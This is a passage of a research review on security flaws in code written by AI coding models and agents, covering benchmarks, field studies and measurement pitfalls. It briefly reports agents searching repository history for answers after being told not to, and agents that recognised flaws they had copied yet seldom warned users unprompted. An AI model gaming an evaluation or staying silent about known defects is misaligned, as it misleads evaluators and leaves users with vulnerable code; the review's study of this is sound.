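No one appears to have published a rate at which coding agents create cloud roles with overly broad permissions. The nearest evidence is how often people review agents' changes to deployment files, which include cloud settings. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined pull requests merged in summer 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files. Depending on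 the dataset, maintainers merged 43% to 56% of these without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes.

Among contributors who lacked permission to change the repository directly, the odds of human review were 64% lower for agents' pull requests than for people's. The person running the agent may still have read the changes before merging them. An over-broad role could go unnoticed in an unreviewed change, but many deployment files don't involve permissions.

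## Vulnerable code in controlled studies

Researchers in a controlled study write the tasks, so they know what the code should do and can often test it with an attack designed for the task, whereas someone auditing a stranger's app has to guess what its owner intended. But the researchers' choice of tasks also affects which flaws are likely to appear, and this can change the result more than the choice of model does.

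### Models tested alone

The best-known early figures, now outdated, come from Pearce and colleagues (2022), who gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios covering 18 types of weakness. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. They had picked scenarios where a flaw was likely, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary code is vulnerable. When Majdinasab and colleagues repeated part of the test with a newer Copilot, the rate was about 27%.

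Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has published a series of tests of newer models since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. Each task gives the model a function to complete and a comment describing what the function should do. Safe and unsafe code could both satisfy the comment, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code.

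The four flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (XSS) and log injection. In XSS, a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code in other people's browsers. In log injection, a visitor's text reaches a log file unfiltered and can add false entries.

Veracode (2026) reported in October that models passed 62% of tasks on average, leaving a flaw in the other 38%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%, and left a flaw in 27%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares the October results for each type of flaw with July's, and this comparison shows much less progress than the average pass rate does.

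| Share of tasks without the flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Veracode's headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

If each type of flaw has the same number of tasks, the headline figure should equal the mean of the figures for the four types. It was about six points above that mean in spring and 12 points above it by October. Vonk noticed the October mismatch and found no explanation for it. The breakdowns by type may include older models that the headline figure leaves out, which would make the breakdowns slower to change.

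The headline figure also covers a different set of models each time, 11 in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. Veracode gives the previous high as 68%, but the new high of 73% is only one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini eleven months earlier. The newest models are probably somewhat safer than those of a year ago, but the six-point rise is a doubtful measure of the improvement.

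Small differences between models mean little on a test of this size. If a model attempts each task once, one task is worth 1.25 points. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about two tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in Python, from 70% to 85%, is three tasks out of 20. Veracode warns that this gain does not mean real Python applications became 15% safer.

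October's scores varied far more by type of flaw (about 13% to 87%) than by model (44% to 73%). The average would have been near 86% if the test had included only the SQL and cryptography tasks, and 15% if it had included only the other two flaws. Veracode's explanation is that a model can avoid SQL injection by recognising a familiar pattern in one place, but must follow a visitor's text through the program to avoid log injection. That is plausible, but the test didn't measure how human programmers do on the same tasks, and they may also write unfiltered text to a log when they aren't thinking about security.

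Java scored lowest, at 31% in October, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three languages. Veracode suspects this is because models learned from large amounts of old Java code written before modern security frameworks.

### "Secure" and "working and secure" are different rates

Veracode reports that the code is syntactically correct more than 95% of the time, but it doesn't report whether the code does what it was meant to do, so a function that does nothing useful could pass the security check.

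In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report published a test of whether AI models write code that both works and is secure. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for it but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

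A test like this can produce three different rates, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt 100 tasks.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw | 20 | 30 |
| Works, has the flaw | 30 | 60 |
| Doesn't work, no flaw | 40 | 8 |
| Doesn't work, has the flaw | 10 | 2 |
| **Secure** (all answers without the flaw) | 60% | 38% |
| **Working and secure** | 20% | 30% |
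| **Secure among working** | 20 of 50 = 40% | 30 of 90 = 33% |

The newer model solves more tasks safely, but its "secure" rate is much lower because many of the older model's answers were too broken to contain the flaw. The newer model's "secure among working" rate is also lower. The "working and secure" rate is the most useful for choosing a model, since it measures how often the model produces code worth having. The "secure among working" rate describes the code that ends up in a project if the user discards broken code and keeps the rest.

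Lagonsin seems to confuse two of these rates. The article states that two-thirds to three-quarters of working outputs contained the flaw, but that is roughly the share of all outputs that either contained the flaw or didn't work. Based on the published ranges, the share of working outputs with the flaw could be anywhere from 57% to 75%.

### Agents in existing repositories

Much programming consists of changing existing programs. SusVibes, one of the two benchmarks Kabanov used, imitates this with open-source projects and vulnerabilities they once had. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 186 tasks, each of which asks an agent for a feature without saying how to build it safely. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in SWE-Agent, solved 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely. Of its working solutions, 79.3% were insecure, which implies that it solved about 57%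 of the tasks correctly.

Endor Labs runs agents newer than Claude 4 Sonnet on the same tasks and publishes a leaderboard. Each task includes the project's full history, which can reveal how the maintainers wrote the feature, and Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that agents often searched this history after being told not to. Claude Opus 4.8 and other new models later appeared to do well, until Endor Labs found more cheating and some scoring errors. In the corrected results, published in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, Cursor with GPT-5.5 is still the most secure combination, and agents still do much worse on security than on functionality. This conclusion suits Endor Labs, a security vendor, but the company lowered some of the scores because of problems that any benchmark built from public code would face.

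Agents can also imitate the code in an existing project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy its security flaws along with its style. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository.

In one experiment, agents had to build a new web backend, the part of an application that runs on the server, under three conditions. In the first, the new backend's folder was next to several finished backends containing flaws that could also occur in the new one. In the second, those flaws had been fixed. In the third, there were no other backends. The new backend didn't depend on the finished ones, and the prompt didn't mention them. Three agents attempted each of 96 tasks three times in each condition, and the researchers ran functional tests and real attacks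 against the results.

The other experiment used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed the code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it. Depending on the version of the task, similar code elsewhere in the project included or omitted the necessary safety check, such as testing that data fits before copying it. Five agents made five attempts at each version. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so.

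The paper's averages are differences in percentage points between success rates, and each one compares different conditions.

| Experiment | Comparison | Average difference | Largest for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web backends | Insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 | −4.5 |
| Web backends | Secure neighbours against none | +4.4 | +9.0 |
| Web backends | Insecure neighbours against secure ones | −7.8 | −12.5 |
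| C and C++ projects | Insecure similar code against secure | −35.4 | −49.0 |

The 3.4-point figure is the best estimate of the harm done by insecure examples that the agent doesn't need to read. It isn't comparable with the 35.4-point figure, because an agent filling a gap in a C program has to read the surrounding code and there was no neutral version of the project to compare with. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most affected, succeeding in 91% of attempts when similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure.

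The large effect applies to projects that already contain code much like what the agent has to write. Sun and colleagues started with 1,507 known vulnerabilities, found 253 with a suitable fix and similar code nearby, examined about 50 by hand and kept 20. With so few tasks the average is imprecise, although the effect was in the same direction for all five agents. The C experiment also had no functional tests, so some attempts counted as secure may have compiled without doing what the task required.

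When the agents saw bad code, they reproduced the specific pattern that fitted their task rather than becoming careless in general. Neighbouring code with unrelated flaws made little difference.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether the new code contained any bugs, the agents identified the reproduced flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar, equally flawed code. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the experiment supports this one because only the surrounding code had changed.

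### People using an assistant

When a model is tested alone, no user is there to reject its bad suggestions. Perry and colleagues (2023) had people solve security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

Sandoval and colleagues (2023) reached a milder conclusion in a trial in which 58 students wrote a program in C. Students with an assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than students without one, so the result is also compatible with no difference.

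Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues chose problems in which security was the main difficulty, so a bad suggestion led directly to a vulnerability. The C program was an ordinary list-handling exercise in which students could introduce memory errors with or without help. Both samples were also small.

Neither trial is a good guide to current agents. In both, early assistants only suggested code, and participants decided what to keep. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent may never read the code. The misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues found could matter more in that case, but they didn't test this.

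### How prompts and detectors change the result

Some studies report flaws in every script they tested. Such a result is less remarkable than it sounds when the scripts are long and any warning counts. If a script has 20 functions and each has a 15% chance of triggering a warning, the chance that the script triggers at least one is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) shows how much both the prompts and the detector can change the measured rate of vulnerabilities. The study tested seven models on 500 prompts each and found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 outputs. The prompts were split equally among five categories, and the rates were 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. The 55.8% is the average of these five rates, so leaving out the arithmetic and memory prompts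 would have lowered it to about 42%.

The choice of detector made an even bigger difference. On a subset of 250 outputs, the researchers compared their own detector, COBALT, with widely used tools.

| Detector, on the same 250 outputs | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| COBALT, all findings | 64.8% |
| COBALT, findings backed by a mathematical proof | 36.0% |
| Semgrep and Bandit combined | 7.6% |

The proofs come from Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. Suppose a C function reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each. If the computer stores the size in 32 bits, results above 2³² − 1 start again from zero. When *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the function needs 2³² + 4 bytes but reserves only 4, then writes more than a billion numbers into that space. Z3 can find this value of *n*, whereas Semgrep and Bandit look for suspicious patterns in the text of the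 code. CodeQL, a more elaborate analyser, missed all 90 proven cases.

A proof that a dangerous number exists doesn't show that an attacker can supply it. The proof here also assumes 32-bit sizes, and the example would not wrap round with the 64-bit sizes that most current computers use. Blain and Noiseux triggered faults in six of the seven cases they selected and ran, so at least some of the findings are real. They founded the company that makes COBALT, and the comparison favours their product. The true rate for these 250 outputs is probably below 64.8% but well above 7.6%, since the common tools can't detect this kind of arithmetic error.

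A similar spread appears between studies. AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026) found flaws in 19.1% of the samples from GPT-5.2 and 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Veracode's spring test, which covered the same generation of models, found flaws in 45% of tasks on average. AppSec Santa used only 89 samples per model, so the gap between its two models is just nine samples. In Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, Semgrep flagged twice as many samples as CodeQL, so a difference in tools alone could turn a rate of 19% into 38%.

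These problems shrink when people and models do the same tasks and the same detector checks both. In one such comparison, human samples averaged 1.62 issues and AI samples averaged between 1.75 and 2.10. The AI code therefore had 8% to 30% more issues per sample, a much smaller difference than rates of 40% or 60% with no human baseline might suggest.

The difference per line could be larger. If the AI samples were about half as long as the human ones, as in Improta and colleagues' pairs, 8% to 30% more issues per sample would mean 2.2 to 2.6 times as many per line. The average number of issues also doesn't reflect how serious they are, and it counts one sample with ten warnings the same as ten samples with one each. Still, among controlled studies, only a matched comparison can show whether AI code is worse than what a person would have written for the same job.

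### What security instructions change

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code, and its measured effect ranges from almost nothing to a large improvement. Blain and Noiseux added explicit security instructions to 50 prompts for five models. The share of flagged outputs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and one model did slightly worse. In Kabanov's test, a sentence telling the model to follow security best practice raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by 1 to 8 percentage points on repository tasks.

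Sun and colleagues found that a similar sentence helped much more. It substantially improved the web backends that agents built with no neighbouring code to copy. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 68% when similar code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when it was secure. When Deng and colleagues reran past failures with security instructions, flaws returned less than half as often as without them.

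The type of flaw explains part of this. In Blain and Noiseux's test, instructions helped a little with authentication and cryptography but hardly at all with memory allocation, where their detector checks for a guard that programmers often omit. Newer models may also follow such instructions better. Blain and Noiseux tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while Sun and colleagues tested models from 2026.

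A warning about the existing code works differently from a general request for security. Sun and colleagues told agents to be careful not to bring in bugs from code already in the repository. In the C projects, this warning narrowed the gap between results with secure and insecure surrounding code for every agent. Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either the warning or the general request. In the web experiment, agents benefited less from secure surrounding code when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style. The warning apparently made agents rely less on all the surrounding code, whether secure or insecure.

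An instruction to match the project's style widened the gap in the C projects to between 39 and 55 points. For one agent, it also doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code in the web experiment, from 4.5 points to 9.0. Many teams give their agents this instruction for good reasons, but in a project with old flaws it can make new code less secure.

Adding steps to the process helps more than adding sentences to the prompt. In Kabanov's test, having the model first write a threat model, which lists the ways someone might attack the feature, raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. With both steps, the process used four to five times as much computing, and about half the tasks still ended in failure. In some cases the right defence appeared in the model's plan but not in its code. Asking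 models to reason harder did not make their answers more secure, and it halved the number of working solutions.

Review works because models are better at spotting these flaws than at avoiding them. Blain and Noiseux asked models for a security review of 89 of the models' own outputs, each containing a proven flaw, and the models identified 70 of them (78.7%). Every output in that test was vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would have flagged safe code. A reviewer that raises too many false alarms wastes time, and an agent that acts on them may break working code.

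## Vulnerable code in public repositories and recorded sessions

Field studies reflect real work better than benchmarks because researchers don't choose the tasks. But researchers have to work out which code came from AI, and they usually judge its security with a scanner because nobody has written a security test for each program.

### Files with an AI credit

The first studies searched GitHub for comments in which developers credited an AI tool. Fu and colleagues (2023) ran static analysis tools on snippets credited to assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and the tools flagged roughly 30% of the Python snippets and 25% of the JavaScript ones. These figures come from early assistants and are now of historical interest.

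Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, describe a larger search from February 2024, which returned 82,413 results for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". Removing duplicates, documents and unsupported languages left 10,387 files, and they kept the 7,703 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They then dropped 586 files in which the phrase wasn't in a comment, including 280 where the search had matched the word "from" in an import statement.

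CodeQL found at least one weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%). The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript, depending on the AI tool. These rates are lower than Fu and colleagues', even though a whole file gives a scanner more to flag than a snippet does. Part of the difference is probably because Schreiber and Tippe used only CodeQL, which flags fewer samples than some other tools.

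Many of these weaknesses would be of no use to an attacker. Schreiber and Tippe ran a set of CodeQL checks that covers maintainability as well as security, and counted every result with a CWE number. One weakness they found is failing to release a resource, for example by leaving a file open. That can slow or crash a program but rarely lets anyone break in.

People may also have written some of the flawed code. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first flaw was a median of 43 lines and a mean of 121 lines below the nearest comment. If a developer credited ChatGPT for one short function near the top of a file, their method would attribute every later flaw in the file to ChatGPT.

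The per-line results are unreliable. Schreiber and Tippe report one weakness per 1,739 lines in Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines in ChatGPT's, and conclude that Copilot did better. But by their own totals, ChatGPT did slightly better, with 2,468 weaknesses in 565,991 lines of Python (one per 229 lines), compared with Copilot's 238 in 38,697 lines (one per 163).

The larger problem is that few people add such comments. Schreiber and Tippe suggest that the sample leans towards students, less experienced developers and projects with strict documentation rules. Beginners may accept whatever the model writes, while people who document their sources may also check the code carefully. Nobody knows which group had more influence on the 12.1%.

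ChatGPT accounted for about 92% of the files, so most of the sample is probably code that people copied from a chat window. Any signature a coding agent leaves is in the commit, where this search wouldn't find it. Schreiber and Tippe also didn't scan uncredited files from the same repositories, so the rate has no human baseline.

### Authorship guessed from style

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid depending on credits by running their classifier on every file change in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories from January 2022 to mid-2025, and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

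The classifier was often wrong on its own test set, and it may be worse on real projects. All the human examples in that set date from 2008 to 2010, which guarantees that no language model wrote them, while the AI examples came from 11 recent models working on 165 assigned tasks. The classifier could therefore get examples right just by telling old code from new. It might then mistake recent human code for AI code, since a person writing in 2024 uses libraries and conventions that didn't exist in 2010. The test set can't reveal this error because it contains no recent human code.

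The classifier labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written, compared with 45% of TypeScript files. On its test set, it mislabelled about 29% of human-written files as AI-written, so it would report roughly that share even for a language in which nobody used AI. Correcting for these errors and for AI-written files mislabelled as human, with the formula in the first section, gives an AI share of about 39% for TypeScript and −7% for Java. A negative share is impossible, so the classifier's error rates on real repositories must differ from those on the test set.

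The security findings depend on the same labels. The classifier attributed less than 25% of the vulnerabilities to AI and the rest to people. AI's share is again lower than false positives alone would produce.

Wang and colleagues also report that vulnerabilities labelled as AI-written were about as severe as the others, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 against 7.1. A larger share of the AI-labelled vulnerabilities was open to attack over a network (86.8% against 80.8%). That difference could arise without AI involvement if the classifier tends to label modern web code as AI-written. The study can't show how often AI-written code is vulnerable.

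### SWE-chat records who wrote each line

In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues collect logs of coding-agent sessions that developers publish on GitHub, so the researchers don't have to guess which code an agent wrote. The developers record the logs with Entire, an open-source tool that links each session to the resulting commits. Entire saves temporary checkpoints during the session and compares them with the final commit to determine which lines came from the agent.

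They sort the work into three modes. In human-only coding, the agent wrote none of the committed lines, though it may have explained code or helped with debugging. In collaborative coding, it wrote some, but less than 99%, of them. In vibe coding, it wrote at least 99%.

To count security flaws, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep on each repository before and after each commit, and considered only the files that the commit changed. A finding that appears only in the second scan counts as introduced, and one that appears only in the first counts as fixed. If a file had 12 findings and a commit removed one and added two, they would record two introduced and one fixed. The 11 older findings still in the file wouldn't count against whoever made the commit.

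In one finding, the agent wrote Python code that inserts user-controlled text into a system command. If the user supplied a separator followed by "rm -rf ~", the computer would run that too and delete the user's files. The standard fix is to pass the command and the text as separate items, so that the system never treats the text as a command.

Baumann and colleagues released the first version of the dataset in April 2026 and the second in September. The second has more than three times as many sessions, from 707 repositories instead of 205. The table gives Semgrep findings per 1,000 added lines.

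| Mode | Introduced, April | Introduced, September | Fixed, September | Introduced minus fixed, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Collaborative | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Vibe coding | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

In September, vibe-coded commits introduced one finding per 2,100 added lines, about 3.8 times the human-only rate of one per 8,300. The rate for collaborative commits was only slightly above the human-only rate. This is the best field evidence that code written almost entirely by agents has more security flaws per line, because it combines reliable attribution, a before-and-after scan and a comparison group from the same dataset. But the size of the difference is very uncertain.

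### How stable is the ratio?

In April, the vibe-coding rate was about nine times the human-only rate. The ratio then fell to 3.8 because the vibe-coding rate dropped by more than a third and the human-only rate rose by half.

The newer sessions must have shown an even smaller gap to bring the average down that far. Suppose the September data contain exactly three times as many lines in each mode as the April data, and the method didn't change. The rates in the newer two-thirds would then be

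vibe coding: (3 × 0.47 − 0.76) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33

human-only: (3 × 0.12 − 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.14

which gives a ratio of about 2.3. This is only a rough estimate, because the number of lines may not have grown in step with the number of sessions. Newer models might account for some of the improvement. So might a change in who was taking part, since Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69% and hundreds of new projects joined.

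The vibe-coding rate also seems to rest on a small part of the data. Baumann and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.13. If that rate pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits could supply at most about 6% of them, even with the most favourable rounding, because each percentage point of lines that shifts from human-only to vibe-coded commits raises the overall rate by 0.0035. In that case, a few projects with many findings could change the vibe-coding rate considerably.

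The 6% ceiling is consistent with vibe coding's 41% share of sessions in April, because the ceiling is a share of lines, not sessions. One large human-only commit can add more lines than dozens of small vibe-coded ones, particularly if it includes data or documentation. Semgrep rarely flags anything in such files, so if Baumann and colleagues counted those lines, the human-only rate would be lower than the rate for program code alone.

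### What Semgrep counted as a vulnerability

Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of the findings. One flags steps in GitHub Actions jobs that a project identifies by a tag such as "v4" instead of an exact commit.

The rule exists because a step's maintainer can move the "v4" tag to different code at any time. An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can point the tag at malicious code. Every project that uses the tag will then run that code in its next job, with access to the job's secrets. Projects can prevent this by naming the commit's full identifier, a long string that always refers to the same code.

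The advice is sound, but an attacker could exploit a project's use of a tag only after compromising the maintainer. Tags are also the usual way to choose a version, and both agents that Sharma and colleagues tested used them. If an agent sets up a new project with an automated test job that has four steps using tags, Semgrep can report four findings even though the program itself contains no insecure line. "Finding" is therefore a more accurate word than "vulnerability" for what SWE-chat measures.

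The effect on the comparison depends on how the two rules' findings were distributed across modes. If they made up 46% of findings in every mode, leaving them out would nearly halve all the rates, to about 0.25 for vibe coding and 0.065 for human-only work, but the ratio between those two would still be 3.8.

But people may often use vibe coding to start new projects, which is when they create most of these job files. As a hypothetical example, the two rules might produce 80% of the findings in vibe-coded commits and 40% of the findings elsewhere, which would fit the overall figure of 46% if vibe-coded commits had about 15% of all findings. Without those rules, the rates would then be about 0.09 and 0.07, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. However, the second rule may catch flaws that matter more than tags do. Rates for each rule within each mode would show how much the two rules affect the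 ratio.

The remaining findings include more familiar flaws, such as SQL injection, command injection and path traversal, in which an attacker uses a specially written file name to reach files outside the intended folder. Semgrep also misses many flaws, especially missing permission checks, which Deng and colleagues' audit found in most vibe-coded apps. The true number of flaws per line in every mode could therefore be higher than SWE-chat reports.

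### What the human-only group represents

Everyone in SWE-chat uses a coding agent, so human-only commits don't show how people work without AI. The agent may have suggested the approach that the person then typed in. Code that a developer pasted from a separate chatbot would probably also count as human, because Entire tracks only the agents it supports. Both would make the difference between the human-only and vibe-coding rates smaller than the difference between vibe coding and work done entirely without AI.

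Differences between the projects could push the ratio the other way. Developers may write delicate changes to an established product themselves and leave a weekend prototype to the agent. Building a new web application creates more opportunities for injection flaws than changing a button's colour. Baumann and colleagues didn't match commits by developer, project or type of task, so some of the gap may come from what people ask agents to build.

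Less careful checking may also contribute. In the April data, users kept 65% of the code the agent had left in the files during vibe coding, compared with 44% in collaborative sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have suited the request better, or users may have looked at it less closely. If users looked less closely, part of the higher flaw rate is due to how they worked and would shrink if they reviewed the code.

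The sample is also unusual. It includes only people who publish their sessions, and it has no private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company behind the logging tool. Developers who know that strangers can read their prompts may also work more carefully than others.

### Pull requests about security

SWE-chat covers all kinds of work, while two other studies looked only at agents' security-related pull requests. Both drew these from the public collection of 33,596 pull requests that Singla and colleagues used to study packages.

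Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched the titles and descriptions of AI-generated pull requests for terms such as "injection", "race condition" and "vulnerability". They found 1,047 candidates and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones, leaving 675. Like Baumann and colleagues, they scanned each project with Semgrep before and after the change. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one Semgrep finding.

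The 15% rate applies only to the 675 pull requests, not to all agent pull requests. The 675 are 2% of the collection, and they deal with security-sensitive code such as input checks and login systems, where a scanner has more to flag. Rabbi and colleagues didn't scan the other 98% or any human pull requests, so the rate has no baseline.

The most common type of weakness also depends heavily on how one counts. The scans produced 853 findings, and 306 of them (36%) were inefficient regular expressions. These are text-matching patterns that can take so long on certain inputs that an attacker can freeze the program. Of the 306 cases, 289 came from Copilot pull requests that maintainers rejected, and only 15 of those pull requests had any findings at all. One pull request in the study had 109 findings. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that AI systems often write such patterns, but a few bad submissions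 account for most of the apparent trend.

Review did little to keep the findings out. The results for each agent can be added up by outcome.

| Outcome | Pull requests | Added at least one finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |
| All | 675 | 104 | 15.4% |

Maintainers merged pull requests with findings about as readily as those without. They may have missed the flaws or judged the warnings harmless. Rabbi and colleagues didn't check whether the findings were exploitable, so the data fit either explanation. Open pull requests had the highest rate of findings, but there were too few of them to show that maintainers were holding back the risky ones.

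Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found nearly twice as many security-related pull requests in the same collection. Their keyword search returned 2,598 candidates. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 1,293, or about 4% of the collection. Every pull request that matched "CVE" or "encryption" was about security, compared with 13% to 37% of those that matched broad terms such as "patch" and "token".

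The two studies define security changes differently but found that maintainers accept them at similar rates. Maintainers had merged 61.5% of the closed pull requests in Siddiq and colleagues' sample and 61.8% in Rabbi and colleagues'. Siddiq and colleagues report that maintainers merged agents' security changes less often than agents' other changes and took longer to decide. They didn't test whether the changes were correct, so their results show that reviewers are more cautious with security changes, but not whether this caution keeps out incorrect ones.

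### Counts without a denominator

Some widely quoted figures are counts of flaws, with no measure of how much code AI produced. They can show that a problem exists and is growing, but not how likely a given piece of AI code is to be vulnerable.

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar traces published CVEs back to the commits that introduced them and checks those commits for signs that an AI tool was used. These cases are more serious than most scanner findings, because someone has confirmed and published each vulnerability. But the project doesn't count the AI-written commits that caused no CVE, so its total can't be turned into a rate. The total also leaves out AI-written code that shows no such signs and flaws that nobody has found yet.

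Such a count could rise because agents are writing worse code, because they are writing more of it, because developers are leaving more signatures, or because researchers are finding more flaws of every kind. There is evidence for the last of these. *Agents on the Patch Path* reports that GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed security advisories between January and late September 2026, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 in each of the three previous years. With that many more disclosures, the number linked to AI would probably have grown even if AI code had become no more dangerous.

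Apiiro's best-known claim has the same weakness, because it doesn't account for how much AI code was written. The company, which sells software-security tools to large businesses, reported in 2025 that monthly security findings from AI-generated code in its customers' repositories had risen tenfold in six months. If those customers also produced ten times as much AI code over that period, the number of findings per line wouldn't have changed. Growth on that scale is plausible, since GitGuardian saw Claude Code's public commits grow far faster in 2025. The increase therefore doesn't show that AI code is ten times as dangerous as human code, though many people have read it that way.

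Company code is still worth studying because none of the academic field studies in this section covers it. Apiiro could make its evidence much more informative by publishing findings per 1,000 lines for AI and human code in the same repositories.

### Security fixes by agents

Agents also repair flaws, so the number they introduce doesn't measure their net effect on security. A project could become safer even if its agent regularly made mistakes, as long as it fixed more flaws than it added.

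Agents are taking part in a growing share of published security fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* searched the commits cited in 35,774 reviewed GitHub advisories for signs of a coding agent. Manual checks removed 29 false matches, all involving one of two human contributors who share the name Devin with a coding agent, and left 469 advisories. In 448 of these, a cited commit credits an AI tool, most often Claude. In the other 21, the commit only added an instruction or settings file for an agent.

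The 469 advisories were 1.0% of all advisories published in 2025 and 4.1% of those published in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. The real share is probably higher, because many fixes carry no AI signature and some advisories don't cite a commit that the researchers could check.

About 53% of the vulnerabilities had high or critical severity, close to the 50% among other advisories from the same months. Missing login checks were more than twice as common as in the other advisories. So was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Cross-site scripting was half as common. The researchers warn that these differences may reflect which projects adopted agents early rather than what agents are good at fixing.

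The advisories don't show how well the agents did the work. A cited commit may contain tests, or the fix copied to an older version, instead of the original fix. Credit to an agent doesn't show how much of the code it wrote, and the researchers didn't test whether the repairs held. They also didn't check who introduced the vulnerabilities, so an agent may sometimes have been fixing another agent's mistake.

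Siddiq and colleagues found that agents' security work most often consisted of supporting improvements, such as tests, documentation, configuration changes and better error handling, rather than fixes for specific flaws. These improvements can prevent later problems, but scanners that look for known insecure patterns don't measure that benefit.

SWE-chat is the only study here that measures fixes and new findings in the same code. In the September data, human-only commits fixed about one finding for every three they introduced, collaborative commits one for every two, and vibe-coded commits one for every six. Net of fixes, collaborative commits added 0.07 findings per 1,000 lines, about the same as human-only commits at 0.08, while vibe-coded commits added 0.39.

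That comparison is somewhat unfair to vibe coding, because an agent building a new project has no existing flaws to fix. Per 1,000 added lines, vibe-coded commits fixed twice as many findings as human-only commits. Semgrep also counts a finding as fixed whenever it disappears, even if someone just deleted the feature.

Other evidence on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes is weak. Wang and colleagues report in one analysis that AI accounted for a larger share of introduced vulnerabilities than of fixes in every programming language. In another, they report that AI's share of fixes was 3 to 5 percentage points higher than its share of introductions throughout 2022. These results are hard to reconcile, and both depend on the unreliable classifier. Rabbi and colleagues counted the findings that security-related pull requests added but not those they removed, so their data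 can't show whether these changes helped overall. Singla and colleagues found that agents introduced slightly more vulnerable packages than they fixed.

Subtracting one count from the other also doesn't account for how much each flaw matters. Most of the published advisories concern packages that other software depends on, so one repair can protect thousands of programs. A scanner finding in a hobby project may affect only its author. An agent could therefore introduce more scanner findings than it removes and still reduce the harm from attacks, or fix many minor warnings while adding one serious flaw. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to follow the same projects over time, confirm which flaws attackers can exploit, and record who introduced and who fixed each one.

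## How far controlled and deployed rates differ, and why

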